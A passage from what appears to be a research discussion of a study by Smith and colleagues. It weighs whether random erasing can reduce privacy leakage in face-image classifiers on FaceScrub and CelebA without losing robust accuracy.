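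Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off. Random erasing looks like a candidate in their FaceScrub results, where it lowered leakage by 26.5 points as measured by the standard evaluator and 21 by the robust one, and lowered robust accuracy by less than two points at either $\epsilon$. But those results come from a single classifier, and on CelebA random erasing lowered both test accuracy and robust accuracy.
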